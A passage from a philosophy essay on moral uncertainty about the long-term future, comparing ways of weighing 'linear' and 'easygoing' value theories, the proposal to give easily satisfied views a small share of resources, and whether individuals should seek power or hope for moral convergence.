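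| Allocation | Fraction of best, linear view | Fraction of best, easygoing view | Average fraction | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the linear ideal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Everything to the easygoing ideal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99.9% linear, 0.1% easygoing | 0.999 | 1 | 0.9995 | 500 |

If she averages fractions, devoting everything to the linear ideal is as good as devoting everything to the easygoing one, and the split is almost twice as good as either. If she compares absolute stakes, devoting everything to the linear ideal is exactly as good as the split and a thousand times better than devoting everything to the easygoing one.

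If the split weren't available, absolute stakes would favor the linear ideal even at 1 per cent credence, because its expected value would be 10, compared with 0.99 for the easygoing ideal. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that total utilitarianism similarly comes to dominate as the number of lives at stake grows.

An average fraction can also mislead her about thresholds. If people who serve the linear ideal achieve only a tenth of what they could, the split scores 0.1 on the linear view and 1 on the easygoing view. The average is 0.55, just above the threshold for a mostly-great future, but the future is equally likely to be as good as possible or to miss nine tenths of the value.

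### Choosing a common unit

Neither view determines which unit the planner should use. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that multiplying all of a theory's values by the same positive number doesn't change how the theory ranks options, including gambles. A theory can therefore imply that one difference in value is twice as large as another, but not how either compares in size with a difference on another theory.

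Finding a case on which two theories agree doesn't always settle how to compare their units of value. Utilitarians and prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, agree that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one. The book considers a drug that would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and a prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length. If the women are 16, matching the theories on the value of saving one of them makes one prioritarian unit equal to nine utilitarian units. If they are 64, it makes one prioritarian unit equal to nearly twice as many.

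The unit used to compare the stakes across moral theories can determine which theory dominates a decision. For example, total utilitarianism dominates almost every real decision about population if it and average utilitarianism are set to agree about the stakes in a world of one person, but average utilitarianism does if they are set to agree about a world of 10^100 people.

In the planner's case, averaging fractions amounts to a rule that the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed. To give moral theories equal influence, he treats the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on every theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that this gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly all options into two groups. They imagine Sophie, who has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian view on which the best possible option is saving ten billion lives and the worst is forcing ten billion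 people into lives of agony. She has 1 per cent credence in a view that forbids all lying. If the rule covers every possible option, lying to a murderer to save her family is as bad on the second view as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the first, so the rule requires her to tell the truth.

Averaging fractions also has an odd consequence for linear views. If civilization could reach ten times as many stars, each star would count for a tenth as much, though nothing about the stars had changed. The method gives no answer if there is no best possible option, as on an unbounded view that considers every conceivable future. Limiting the method to feasible futures avoids that problem, but makes the weights depend on what is feasible.

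MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalize the *variance* of each theory's values, a measure of how widely those values spread around their average. In the planner's case, if every way of dividing resources between the two ideals counts equally, the easygoing view's scores hardly vary, because nearly all divisions score 1 on it. Equalizing the variances then gives that view about 16 times as much weight as averaging fractions does. But if only the three allocations in the table count, the two methods give almost the same weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, it isn't obvious that there is any principled way to decide how much each option counts.

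Another response is to compare theories only when they share principles strong enough to provide a common unit, as Tarsney does in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*. The planner's two views might qualify if both count the same good lives and differ only about whether more of them keep adding value. A planner could also ignore the less likely view. But if she had 51 per cent credence in the linear view, she would give up everything that matters on the easygoing view to save a thousandth of her resources.

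### Giving easily satisfied views a small share

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend something like the split in Forethought's essay on convergence. They say a small fraction of all resources could achieve a near-best future on many easily satisfied views, and that we should aim to provide it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers an earlier version of the idea, in which 99.99 per cent of resources go to digital minds that turn resources into wellbeing very efficiently, and 0.01 per cent go to humans. That division is about 99.99 per cent as good as the ideal for a total utilitarian, and may be at least 90 per cent as desirable as the ideal from an ordinary human perspective.

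The proposal doesn't require averaging fractions. Let *w* be the value of reaching the easygoing view's ceiling, divided by the value of the best feasible future on the linear view. At equal credence, the split is better than devoting everything to the linear ideal if *w* is greater than 0.001, the share of resources the split gives to the easygoing view. If we average fractions, *w* is 1, so the split is much better. If the two views agree about the value of the first 0.1 per cent of resources, *w* is exactly 0.001, which is why the absolute values tied.

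If the linear view is also fussy, *w* could be much lower. Suppose both views agree about the value of an ordinary good society, but on the linear view the best use of the same resources is 100 times as valuable. Then *w* is 0.00001, and the split is worthwhile only if the planner is more than 99 per cent confident in the easygoing view. Choosing a view that needs even less, such as one that MacAskill's Common-sense Eutopia would satisfy, doesn't change this, because *w* falls along with the share. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that the importance of their proposal depends on how we compare bounded and unbounded views.

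A small share may also not be enough on the easygoing view. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse described people who want their own "neck of the woods" to go well but also want the rest of the future to avoid anything morally repugnant. If the other 99.9 per cent contains something that makes the whole future worthless on the easygoing view, the average fraction falls to 0.4995, slightly less than either undivided allocation achieves. The planner could forbid the repugnant thing. If this reduced the value of the linear ideal by a tenth, the average would be about 0.95. But if the forbidden thing was one of the few extraordinary experiences that are highly valuable on a fussy view, forbidding it could eliminate almost all the value on the linear view.

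According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the larger problem is keeping the bargain once the digital minds are far more numerous and capable than humans. The paper suggests creating a large majority of digital minds who have good lives and want to preserve the arrangement, though it may be wrong to engineer their preferences so precisely. Those who hold the large share therefore need to respect the small one, even if they disagree with the values behind it.

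### Whether to seek power or hope for agreement

If the correct view is fussy and nobody else will come to share your values, you might conclude that you should get as much power as you can. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three possibilities for how widely values might converge. Beings with different preferences might hardly converge at all, even in good conditions. Humans might converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. Or a reasonably large fraction of humans, aliens and AIs might all converge.

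They think convergence among humans alone is less likely than people suppose. If shared human preferences are too weak to guide everyone to such a narrow target, anything strong enough to do so, such as a decisive argument, would probably persuade other beings too. This reasoning assumes a narrow target. On an easygoing view, human preferences might already be similar enough, so it could matter very little which humans are in control, as long as humans are, and that condition could matter a great deal.

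The remaining possibilities are no convergence and broad convergence. Suppose there is no convergence and you hold a billionth of all power. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the future is on track to be a hundred-millionth as good, by your standards, as it would be if you held all power. This fraction is larger than your share of power because you might influence major decisions or gain from moral trade. If you spend your life seeking power and multiply your share by a hundred, the future becomes a millionth as good as it could be.

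Now suppose there is broad convergence, with an 80 per cent chance that civilization survives and an expected score of 0.1 if it does. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds a millionth of the best feasible value, as much as a lifetime of seeking power would. Raising the expected score by slightly more than a millionth does the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse think someone who devoted her life to either could achieve more than this, so they recommend acting mainly as if broad convergence were possible.

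They don't calculate how much one person could achieve, but the conclusion leaves some room for error. If you could raise the expected score by one in 100,000, you would add eight millionths. Seeking power would be better only if you thought a lack of convergence was more than about eight times as likely as broad convergence.

The comparison also assumes that a millionth of the best future matters equally in both cases, which is another choice of common unit. MacAskill has a further reason to focus on broad convergence, though he and Moorhouse call this reason "much more debatable". If there is no convergence, he expects that after reflection his values would be closer to common sense and he would care less about what happens on a cosmic scale. This gives no reason for restraint to someone who would want distant galaxies with or without convergence.

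MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the argument works only for people who are not already extremely powerful. Suppose there is no convergence and someone holds 1 per cent of all power. If the value of the future by her standards is proportional to her share of power, doubling her share adds 0.01. To add as much under broad convergence, she would have to raise the expected score from 0.1 to 0.1125, which is 10,000 times the improvement an ordinary person would need. They say there may be other arguments against seeking power. She would need one, because this argument gives the most powerful people the least reason to hold back.
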